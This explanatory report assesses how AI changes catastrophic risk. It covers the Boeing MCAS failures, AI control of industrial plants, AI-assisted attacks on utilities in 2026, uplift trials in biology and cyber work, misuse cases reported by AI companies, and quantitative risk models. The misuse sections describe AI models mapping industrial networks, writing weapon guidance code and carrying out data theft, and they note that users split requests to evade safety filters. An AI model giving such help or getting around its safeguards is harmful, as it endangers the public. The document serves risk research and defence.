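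The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault while a different crew was flying it. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the others how to cut power to the tail surface. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power. The next crew fought MCAS more than 20 times before losing control.

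Better information might have saved the Lion Air flight, but it did not save the Ethiopian one. By then the FAA had ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for the fault. The Ethiopian pilots discussed the cut-off switches and seem from the flight data to have used them. But the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and the power seems to have been back on shortly before the final dive.

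The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists the nine contributing factors in Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that an Indonesian investigator said the crash would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. Five of the nine were faults in the design, its certification or the pilots' manuals, so they were present on almost every flight. Only the other four, which concerned a badly repaired sensor, its installation, missing log entries and the crew's performance, varied from flight to flight. To use invented probabilities, if each of those four had an independent one-in-five chance of being present, they would all coincide on one flight in 625, compared with about one in two million if all nine factors varied in this way. The second crash came within five months and did not involve the same faulty repair, which suggests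 that the design made a crash much more likely than a list of nine factors implies.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded them only after the second crash.

Outside review had also failed earlier. The FAA authorizes some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data but did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification followed the rules, and the Indonesian report found that relying on one sensor met all the requirements. Compliance is therefore weak evidence of low risk when the rules rest on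 the same mistaken assumption as the design.

Boeing kept MCAS but limited what it can do. According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once and never pushes the nose down harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back. The changes the FAA required also include a working alert for sensor disagreement, new crew procedures and rerouted wiring, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

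### AI that runs a plant

AI already adjusts some industrial processes without waiting for a person's approval. In 2018 Google said an AI system was controlling the cooling in several of its data centres, within limits its engineers had set. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that AI had controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, and the plant later adopted it for regular use. These company announcements don't show how common such control is. Many other industrial AI systems only predict breakdowns or recommend settings that an operator can refuse.

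In December 2025 cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint guidance on AI in industrial control. They advise operators to keep people responsible for safety, to have a fallback for when the AI fails, and not to let language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Companies will have to test such systems and arrange human oversight once the Act's rules for high-risk AI apply.

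Older international standards for safety equipment set four levels of reliability. At the third level, a safety function must fail less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone takes about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure. The testing would have to start again after any update that changed how the AI behaved. A simulator can run thousands of tests, but it covers only the failures it includes, and Boeing's simulator tests left out the failure that later occurred in flight.

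Human oversight is also a barrier with a failure rate, and automation can raise that rate. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators of an automated plant get less practice but still have to handle the hardest situations. Suppose a plant has one dangerous disturbance a year and its operators fail to control one in 100. AI then prevents four-fifths of the disturbances, but the operators are out of practice and fail to control one in ten of the rest:

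without AI: 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 accidents a year

with AI: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 accidents a year

The plant would run more smoothly but have twice as many accidents. If the operators trained often enough to keep their failure rate at one in 100, AI would instead cut accidents by four-fifths. The numbers are invented, but they show why a drop in disturbances doesn't prove that a plant has become safer.

Boeing's fix would only partly work in an industrial plant. Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor is right. That is enough for MCAS, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. But a chemical reaction may keep heating up after its controller switches off, so a plant needs a safe state and a way to reach it that doesn't depend on the AI. If many plants use the same AI, a fault in one may also be present in all the others. The first accident can help the other plants avoid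 a repeat, but only if its owner reports the cause quickly and they act on the report.

### Controllers and safety systems

Large plants usually have two separate layers of automatic control. The controller keeps temperature, pressure and flow in their normal range. The safety system shuts the process down if a measurement reaches a dangerous level. It should have its own sensors, computer and valves, so that one fault can't disable both layers. Damage therefore usually requires both layers to fail. Many plants also have safety devices that contain no software, such as a spring-loaded relief valve that opens when the pressure is too high.

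Accidental faults in well-separated layers are close to independent, but an attacker who has reached the controller may go on to look for the safety system. An invented example shows the difference:

| | Fault | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Controller goes dangerously wrong | once in 10 years | once in 10 years |
| Chance that the safety system fails too | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Damage without a physical device | once in 1,000 years | once in 20 years |
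| Chance that the physical device fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Damage with a physical device | once in 100,000 years | once in 2,000 years |

The physical device makes damage a hundred times rarer in both columns. It prevents about fifty times as much damage in the second column because many more attacks get past the safety system there.

Two attacks show what capable groups have achieved. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, and it is not known to have killed anyone. The 2017 Triton attack reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down and nobody was injured. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute that it linked to the attack.

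Triton did less damage but is the more worrying of the two, because the attackers targeted equipment that protects people's lives. An analyst can't assume that a safety system will fail as rarely against a state's hackers as it does against ordinary faults. But both attacks probably needed a government's resources, so they are weak evidence about what a small group could do.

### Deaths from attacks on industrial plants

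No cyberattack on an industrial plant has been publicly confirmed to have killed anyone. If we count the 16 years from 2010, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/16, or about 19% a year, for attacks that kill at least one person. The limit is the same for attacks that kill at least 50, because the count is also zero.

Counting the attacks that damaged equipment is even less informative, because there have been so few. Besides Stuxnet, Germany's cybersecurity agency reported in 2014 that an attack had badly damaged a steelworks, and in 2022 hackers published a video of what they said was damage to a steelworks in Iran. Even if each such attack had a 63% chance of killing somebody, there would be a 5% chance that none of the three did. Some attackers may also have tried to avoid deaths, in which case their restraint, as well as the plants' defences, would help explain why nobody was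 killed.

Deaths from attacks on hospital computers should be counted separately. In 2025, a London hospital trust said a 2024 cyberattack on its blood-testing provider had contributed to a patient's death by delaying a test result.

An attack could also kill people indirectly by cutting off a service. When a winter storm left millions of Texans without power in February 2021, the state counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold. If a safety system shut down a power station during an attack, it would protect the people nearby, but the shutdown could still endanger those who depend on the station's electricity.

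### What happened in 2026

In early August 2026, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 American states reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian hackers. On 19 August the National Security Agency, the FBI and other federal agencies issued an advisory about a campaign against industrial controllers in the United States. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers were using programs written with AI. The agencies called this "an evolution in threat actor capabilities" and said AI had greatly reduced the expertise and time that such tools require. They did not say who was responsible, but thought the attackers were probably gathering information and preparing for later disruption.

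The physical effects were small. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in some towns the hackers changed the water pressure and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. It also cites a report in *The Telegraph* that Iranian-backed hackers caused a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the country's wider electricity supply. No deaths were reported from the American or British incidents.

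It is also unclear how much AI contributed to this disruption. Suspected Iranian hackers had studied American infrastructure for years, and experts told Sabin that AI was making existing methods quicker and easier without fundamentally changing them. The advisory is good evidence that attackers use AI, but not of how much it helps them.

In January 2026, somebody broke into the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, then used Anthropic's Claude to investigate the network and identify industrial equipment. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) attributes this account to the security company Dragos. Claude helped with work that once needed a specialist, but an attacker who has found the equipment still needs several more steps to harm anyone with it.

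Brian Proctor, who runs the security company Frenos, told Greig that the activity in the advisory was the first half of an operation and that the second half would take little effort. That may be true if the aim is to interrupt a service. To kill people, attackers would usually also have to defeat a separate safety system and any physical safeguards, and the advisory did not report that anyone had done this.

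### Tests of AI against industrial systems

In October 2026 Frenos published tests of ten AI models, which Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, describes. The researchers gave each model information about a possible target and asked it to put together the steps to achieve a stated objective. Of nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan. The results varied enormously, including among open-weight models, which anyone can download:

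| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three highest-scoring models | about 90% |
| Three other models that Frenos considered frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest open-weight model from outside the US | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

With roughly 250 attempts per model, gaps this large can't be due to chance. A low score could mean that a model lacked the skill or that it refused to help. The difference matters for risk because someone may find a way around a refusal, while a lack of skill lasts until a better model appears. Frenos did not name the models, so other researchers can't repeat the comparison.

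The models planned attacks but did not carry them out, and they started with information that a real attacker would have to collect. But Frenos used a fairly simple set-up, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said that a better one could have raised the scores. The test had no group working without AI, so it measures the models' ability and not uplift, which requires a controlled comparison like RAND's cyber trial. Frenos has an interest in alarming results because it sells security services for industrial systems, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

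Better plans add only limited risk if access, the safety system and the physical devices remain as hard to defeat as before. But AI may also lead to more attempts. Doc McConnell, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency, told Alspach that AI mainly increases the volume and pace of ordinary attacks. If so, counting attempts may reveal AI's influence sooner than waiting for a very damaging attack.

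### Help for defenders

Defenders can also use AI to understand unfamiliar equipment. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that a city may depend on a system that is one of only a dozen in existence. He said that designing protection for so few had rarely been worthwhile, but that AI could now make it affordable. The same saving makes it more worthwhile for attackers to study rare systems.

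In the short run, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders. A failed attack often does the attackers little harm, while a utility that installs a faulty update may cut off its own customers. Many utilities are also short of staff and money. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cybersecurity at water utilities but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Most of the evidence on which side gains more is the opinion of security companies, which sell products to defenders. Data on how long utilities take to find and remove intruders, and whether AI is shortening that time, would be more useful.

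Physical safety devices work regardless of who wins this race. A hacker can send a false reading to a computer, but a relief valve's spring responds to the actual pressure. Better AI doesn't change that, so an analyst can assume such a device is about as likely to fail in a software attack as in an accident, provided the plant keeps its safety equipment in working order, which the Bhopal plant did not.

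Devices like relief valves don't exist for every hazard. A relief valve can prevent an explosion but may release the contents of a tank, so toxic materials need further equipment to contain them, and no comparable device can keep a city's power on. Plants can also keep smaller stocks of dangerous material, and utilities can train staff to run essential equipment by hand. A regulator with a limited budget could start by asking each plant's operator which accidents could kill people off-site, and which of those are now prevented only by software.

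## Measuring whether AI makes harm easier

An uplift trial measures how much better people do with an AI model than without one, whereas the Frenos tests look at what models can plan. The trial's method comes from medicine.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give everyone the same task, but let only one group use AI. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group has much more talent or patience than the other, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI. The people who score the results should not know which group produced them.

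The comparison group can usually search the internet, because uplift means the gain over tools that people already have. Keeping AI out of that group has become harder because search engines now put AI-written answers at the top of the page. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unauthorized AI use among the threats to such trials, since it makes the two groups more alike and hides part of the effect. It also notes that organizations define "uplift" differently: RAND counts any improvement in people's performance, while OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one version of a model to the next. Under the second definition, a company could truthfully report little uplift from a new model if the old one already helped a lot.

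Most trials recruit novices because they are easier to find than specialists and because AI might enable them to do something they could not do before. The results don't apply to trained scientists, who are better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes but have less to learn from it.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that the task must be safe even if a beginner gets it wrong, and should resemble work a real attacker would have to do. It should also be so hard that almost nobody manages it without AI, because if most people without AI succeed, the group with AI has little room to do better. An instrument should be able to measure success, so that the result doesn't depend on an observer's impression.

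### Two laboratory trials

Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory, to carry out a routine three-day procedure. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the ChatGPT group and one in the internet-only group succeeded. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without ChatGPT, random assignment would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group 26% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that ChatGPT helped.

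The gap narrowed when people who had failed tried again. The paper gives final totals of four and three, although its description of the second attempts adds up to only two in the comparison group. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck. The pilot was more useful for showing how people and AI work together. While preparing it, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that handled sound and video, which often told volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have.

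*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published laboratory trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 volunteers had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work on five tasks. Three of the tasks made up a core workflow, a harmless stand-in for some of the work involved in producing a virus. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials but no instructions.

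The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The comparison group could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums, but could not post questions. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core workflow.

AI seems to have helped more with the smaller steps. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people had to pass the early stages to reach the later ones, so an early lead tends to persist. In the most basic of the core tasks, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group took about six days less. The difference in success narrowly missed the usual standard for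 statistical significance (p = 0.059), but met it among people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%, p = 0.025). However, the researchers tested several tasks and counted participants in two ways, which makes a result like this more likely to occur by chance.

They also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

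Judging by the volunteers' records, AI may not have helped more because the models often recommended the wrong materials for some tasks, though they gave usable step-by-step instructions for others. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Over the eight weeks, volunteers with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

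### What the trial can rule out

The lower success rate in the AI group doesn't mean that AI made people worse. One more success in that group would have almost erased the difference. The usual formula for the margin of error on a difference between two success rates is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With rates of 5.2% and 6.6% and groups of 77 and 76, the margin is 7.5 percentage points. The observed difference was −1.4 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 9-point fall to a 6-point rise. The formula is only approximate when so few people succeed, and a method better suited to small counts gives a range of −10 to +7.

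AI therefore probably did not raise the completion rate from 7% to 20%. But the trial does not rule out an increase from 7% to 12%, which would matter a great deal if many people were trying. Hong and colleagues expected far more people to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that large. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that almost doubled the completion rate.

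Small effects on rare successes require very large trials. If 5% of people succeed without AI, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an improvement needs roughly these numbers:

| Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 25% | 46 |
| 20% | 72 |
| 10% | 430 |
| 7% | 2,200 |

The last row corresponds to the 1.4-fold improvement that the combined model estimated. A trial would need about 4,400 volunteers to detect an improvement of that size. Measuring how far people get is more practical than measuring only whether they finish, because every participant then provides some information.

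The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to one of its authors, writing for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. He thinks finding a skilled team is a bigger obstacle than money. AI companies release models much faster than anyone can run such trials, and the volunteers gained access to new models during this one. He suggests running a large trial about every six months to check whether quicker tests are still reliable.

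The result surprised most experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict it, including 30 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The table shows the median prediction for each group:

| | Complete the core workflow without AI | Complete it with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
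| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although only 17 of them took part.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's result. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median was 0.7%. A fivefold increase in novices' success roughly doubled the estimated risk, which is plausible because skill is only one barrier and many people who could cause an outbreak are not novices. These estimates are opinions, and they varied widely. Before learning the result, a quarter of the forecasters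 put the chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

### Trials on computers and on paper

AI made a much larger difference when the work took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. People with only the internet got about 5% right, and people with AI got over 17% right. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), and the accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high.

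Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which gave the novices an advantage. Only ten people answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so their individual habits could have affected the results. On one long task, the AI group scored slightly lower than the group without AI (53% against 58%). The researchers suspect that giving everyone the key scientific paper for that task removed much of the benefit of having AI.

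On most sets of problems, the best AI model working alone outscored the novices using AI. The novices sometimes ignored good answers or asked poor questions. Uplift could therefore grow even if the models don't improve, because people could learn to use them better or hand over more of the work.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had mostly small or uncertain effects, even though cyberattacks are carried out entirely on a computer and require no manual skill. The trial, run for RAND from September 2025 to January 2026, gave 157 people three simulated attacks to complete. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so the trial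 provided little evidence about AI's effect on those.

The novices gained most on the opening questions, and Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping them get started. In the Massachusetts laboratory, too, more people in the AI group began each task. If attackers respond the same way, AI may increase the number of people who make a serious attempt, even if it does little to improve their chance of finishing.

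Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is also hard to interpret because AI may have changed who finished. If AI helped some slower people finish, the average for finishers would understate how much time it saved. Refusals also affected the results, since half of the people with AI had at least one request refused. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards.

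### Newer models

None of these trials used a model released in 2026. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026) tested a newer model that Amazon had not yet released. They asked people with limited scientific training to write plans for imaginary attacks with unconventional weapons. One group had only internet search, another had AI from the beginning, and a third wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written each one.

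The study confirmed "material uplift" in one of its four fields. Material uplift here means an improvement that is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Some plans written with AI contained instructions that the graders rated equal to an expert's. Amazon used the results to decide on safeguards, so the results don't describe the model its customers later received.

A study with four fields and two ways of using AI makes at least eight comparisons. If AI had no effect and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34% (1 − 0.95⁸). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter limit of 0.5% for new claims, which would reduce that chance to 4%. Having researchers outside Amazon repeat the study would also help rule out false alarms.

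An earlier RAND study tested models from the summer of 2023 with 15 small teams and found no significant effect on attack plans. Gupta and colleagues found some uplift. Models have improved since the RAND study, but the later study was also larger and could detect smaller effects, so better models may not explain all of the difference.

AI may help trained people too. When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 on written laboratory plans with AI and 0.37 without it. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that Anthropic's 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that the company can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

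The evidence on 2026 models comes mostly from written plans. A new laboratory trial would be more useful than another trial of written plans, because we don't know whether beginners using the newer models would still have the problems that beginners had in 2025.

### Why the results differ

A written test can only measure knowledge and planning. Graders of an attack plan also have to guess whether it would work, since nobody can try it. A laboratory trial shows whether people can turn advice into a result, which requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, concludes that AI is lowering the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It adds that neither the Massachusetts trial nor the computer-based one covers a novice who designs the work with AI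 and has trained people carry it out.

Even a laboratory trial could overestimate AI's effect on the risk of an attack, because it leaves out much of what a real attack requires. Hong and colleagues gave volunteers a working laboratory and all the materials, divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. An attacker would have to obtain everything in secret and combine the steps, and AI advice might not help much with either.

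The trial could also underestimate the effect. Attackers act on their own initiative, so they may be more determined than paid volunteers, and they can work for longer than eight weeks. They can also learn to use AI better than the AI group in the laboratory, two-fifths of whom never showed a model a photograph of their work. METR accepts that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effect.

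Speed matters more to an attacker than to a volunteer in a trial, because an attacker can be caught while preparing. Suppose the police have a 1% chance each week of discovering a plot, and AI cuts the preparation from 52 weeks to 26. The chance of staying undetected rises from 59% (0.99⁵²) to 77% (0.99²⁶), which multiplies the risk by 1.3 even if AI doesn't change the chance that an undetected plot succeeds. In a trial with a fixed deadline, someone who finishes a week late counts as a failure, so researchers should report how long participants took as well as whether they finished.

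The laboratory trial also helps estimate the baseline risk. More than half of the comparison group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, though many experts had expected this to be difficult for beginners. Some of the skill barrier was therefore lower than experts had believed, even without AI. More than nine in ten still failed to complete the core workflow as a whole.

### Misuse that AI companies find

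Trials show what volunteers can do in controlled conditions, while records of misuse show what people try to do with AI in practice. These records have no comparison group, so someone has to judge what would have happened without AI.

Anthropic describes cases it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five involved biological research that could have been used for harm as well as for medicine. In one, AI drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of the company's weaker models, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. The people involved were working scientists, several with links to state programmes, and Anthropic does not claim they intended harm. It found no attack and does not treat the cases as evidence that one is imminent.

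The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* makes the cases sound more clear-cut than they were, although the article mentions Anthropic's uncertainty about the scientists' aims. The company's filters let most of the work through in two of the cases, because they target known weapons and this research was new. Anthropic later banned the accounts. AI probably saved these scientists time, but there is no evidence that it enabled work they could not have done without it.

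The report's cases on conventional weapons come closer to actual violence. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service. A team in Russia wrote software for a swarm of drones that could choose targets without human approval, and tested it in simulation and on some real electronics. Both groups already had relevant expertise and equipment. AI seems to have replaced labour they would otherwise have had to hire, which is still uplift. Anthropic reports no deaths from either project.

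AI's effect is clearest in computer crime. In one case, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A small gang could hardly have worked that fast without automation. Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. This doesn't necessarily contradict RAND's trial, which measured how often ordinary participants succeeded, because Anthropic selected notable cases from its investigations. Those cases show that some people can do a great deal with AI, but not how many tried and failed. Stealing data is also very different from killing people, and even the AI-assisted intrusions into industrial controllers in 2026 caused no reported deaths.

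Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Its investigators also can't see what people do with models they run on their own computers. A skilled user can divide a project into requests that each look harmless, so users who openly state bad intentions are often amateurs. If a company reports twice as many cases next year, misuse may have doubled or the company may have become twice as good at finding it. Readers could tell which only if the company published how many conversations it checked, how it checked them, and how often that method missed test cases.

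Anthropic withheld the names of the biologists and their institutions, which protects people who may be innocent but prevents outsiders from checking its judgement. The company also has reasons to stress the power of its models and the quality of its safeguards. Its report is good evidence that people seek this kind of help, but weak evidence about how often they do or how much they gain.

### Attacks in which somebody used AI

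On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He had shot himself just before the explosion, and seven other people had minor injuries. The police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the sheriff said this was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said the answers repeated information already public and included warnings.

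ChatGPT may have saved Livelsberger some searching, but with his military training he could probably have found the same information without it. The case is evidence that attackers use chatbots, as they used search engines before. It is not evidence that chatbots make attacks deadlier, since nobody else died.

In May 2025 a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four people. According to court documents, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors charged another man with supplying chemicals to him. If the charge was correct, the supplier probably mattered more than the chatbot, because advice about explosives is useless without materials. It's unclear from the chat records how much the AI contributed, since they don't show what the bomber already knew or would have found elsewhere.

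The evidence on organized militant groups comes mostly from interviews and propaganda. Bergen cites accounts from former Boko Haram members that suggest the group has started using AI in its work, but the accounts don't show whether AI made the group's attacks succeed more often or kill more people. Counting the attacks before and after the group started using AI wouldn't show this either, because its money, territory and opponents changed over the same years.

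Islamic State supporters have used AI to make propaganda, including videos with artificial newsreaders in 2024. Such propaganda could lead to more attacks if it brings in recruits. But researchers can count the videos much more easily than the people they persuade, so a rise in AI-made propaganda is a poor measure of how much the danger has grown.

Worldwide deaths from terrorism fell by 28% in 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots. AI therefore probably did not cause a large increase in deaths that year, unless something else reduced them by even more. The worldwide total cannot show whether AI helped a particular group, and it provides almost no information about attacks much larger than those that make up most of the count.

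## Combining the base rate with the effect of AI

A trial can measure how much AI helps people with one stage of a task. To turn that result into a yearly chance of disaster, an analyst also has to estimate everything the trial doesn't measure, including how many people would try. Some analysts estimate each part of a model separately, while others ask experts to estimate the final probability directly.

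### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a procedure for building such models. Murray and colleagues wrote it because AI companies mostly test what their systems can do and set limits on the results, without estimating how much harm would follow.

Nobody can model every possible attack, so the analyst first sorts attacks by attacker, target and method and picks a representative set of scenarios. The analyst then breaks each scenario into four parts: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and the damage if it succeeds. Finally, the analyst estimates these parts for attackers who have little or no AI, which gives the baseline risk.

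The analyst first brings AI into the model in step four, by choosing a measure of its ability, such as its score on a standard test. In step five, experts estimate how each part of the model would change if AI reached a given score. They give a best guess and a range, discuss their reasons, and then answer again, a method known as a Delphi study. In step six, a computer runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws one value for each part from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

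Once experts have linked test scores to risk, an analyst can update the estimate whenever a company releases a better model. But this link is the least certain part of the method, because there is hardly any data on how many extra attacks follow from a higher score.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the six steps to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time already raised the estimated damage. Nine security experts worked through one scenario, and language models simulating experts made estimates for all nine. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, because probabilities can't exceed 100% while one expert can expect ten times as many attackers as another. The simulated experts predicted less uplift and were more certain than the human experts,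 but that doesn't mean they were more accurate. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates are at least easier to check than verbal ones. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly totals don't change, the model is wrong. This check works for cybercrime, which is common. For biological weapons, they note that the lack of recent attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, but by the rule of three that bound is high.

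The first step can also go wrong, because any scenario that the analyst leaves out counts as zero in the total. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) identifies one cause as the "Lucretius problem", which is that people infer future risks only from what they have already experienced. It proposes that analysts systematically write out and refine catastrophic scenarios. There is a precedent in insurance. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and calls for the same requirement for the most severe AI risks. Insurers have a financial reason to take the exercise seriously, but large attacks are so rare that they too would seldom find out whether their prices were right.

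### A model of one scenario

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. His model has six inputs: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could do the technical work, the effect of law enforcement and other obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

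He compares the baseline with a future in which AI meets two conditions. In a randomized trial, it enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete a demanding laboratory task, and it helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts considers satisfactory. He assumes that nobody adds new safeguards. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own figures. The brackets show 90% ranges:

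| | Baseline | AI meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti is more certain that AI would raise the yearly risk several times over than he is about the level of risk with or without it, because both estimates depend on many of the same uncertain inputs. If he has overestimated how many people want to cause an epidemic, for example, both estimates are too high, but the ratio between them barely changes. The overlap between their ranges therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. The reviewers' ratio of six is close to his seven, but they gave their figures after reading his analysis,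 so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be.

The 1.0% is also not a forecast for today. In the Massachusetts laboratory trial, the AI models of mid-2025 probably raised novices' completion rate by no more than about seven percentage points, and may not have raised it at all. The volunteers and tasks differed from those in Righetti's condition, but the result suggests that models of that generation had not met it. No comparable trial exists for the models of late 2026.

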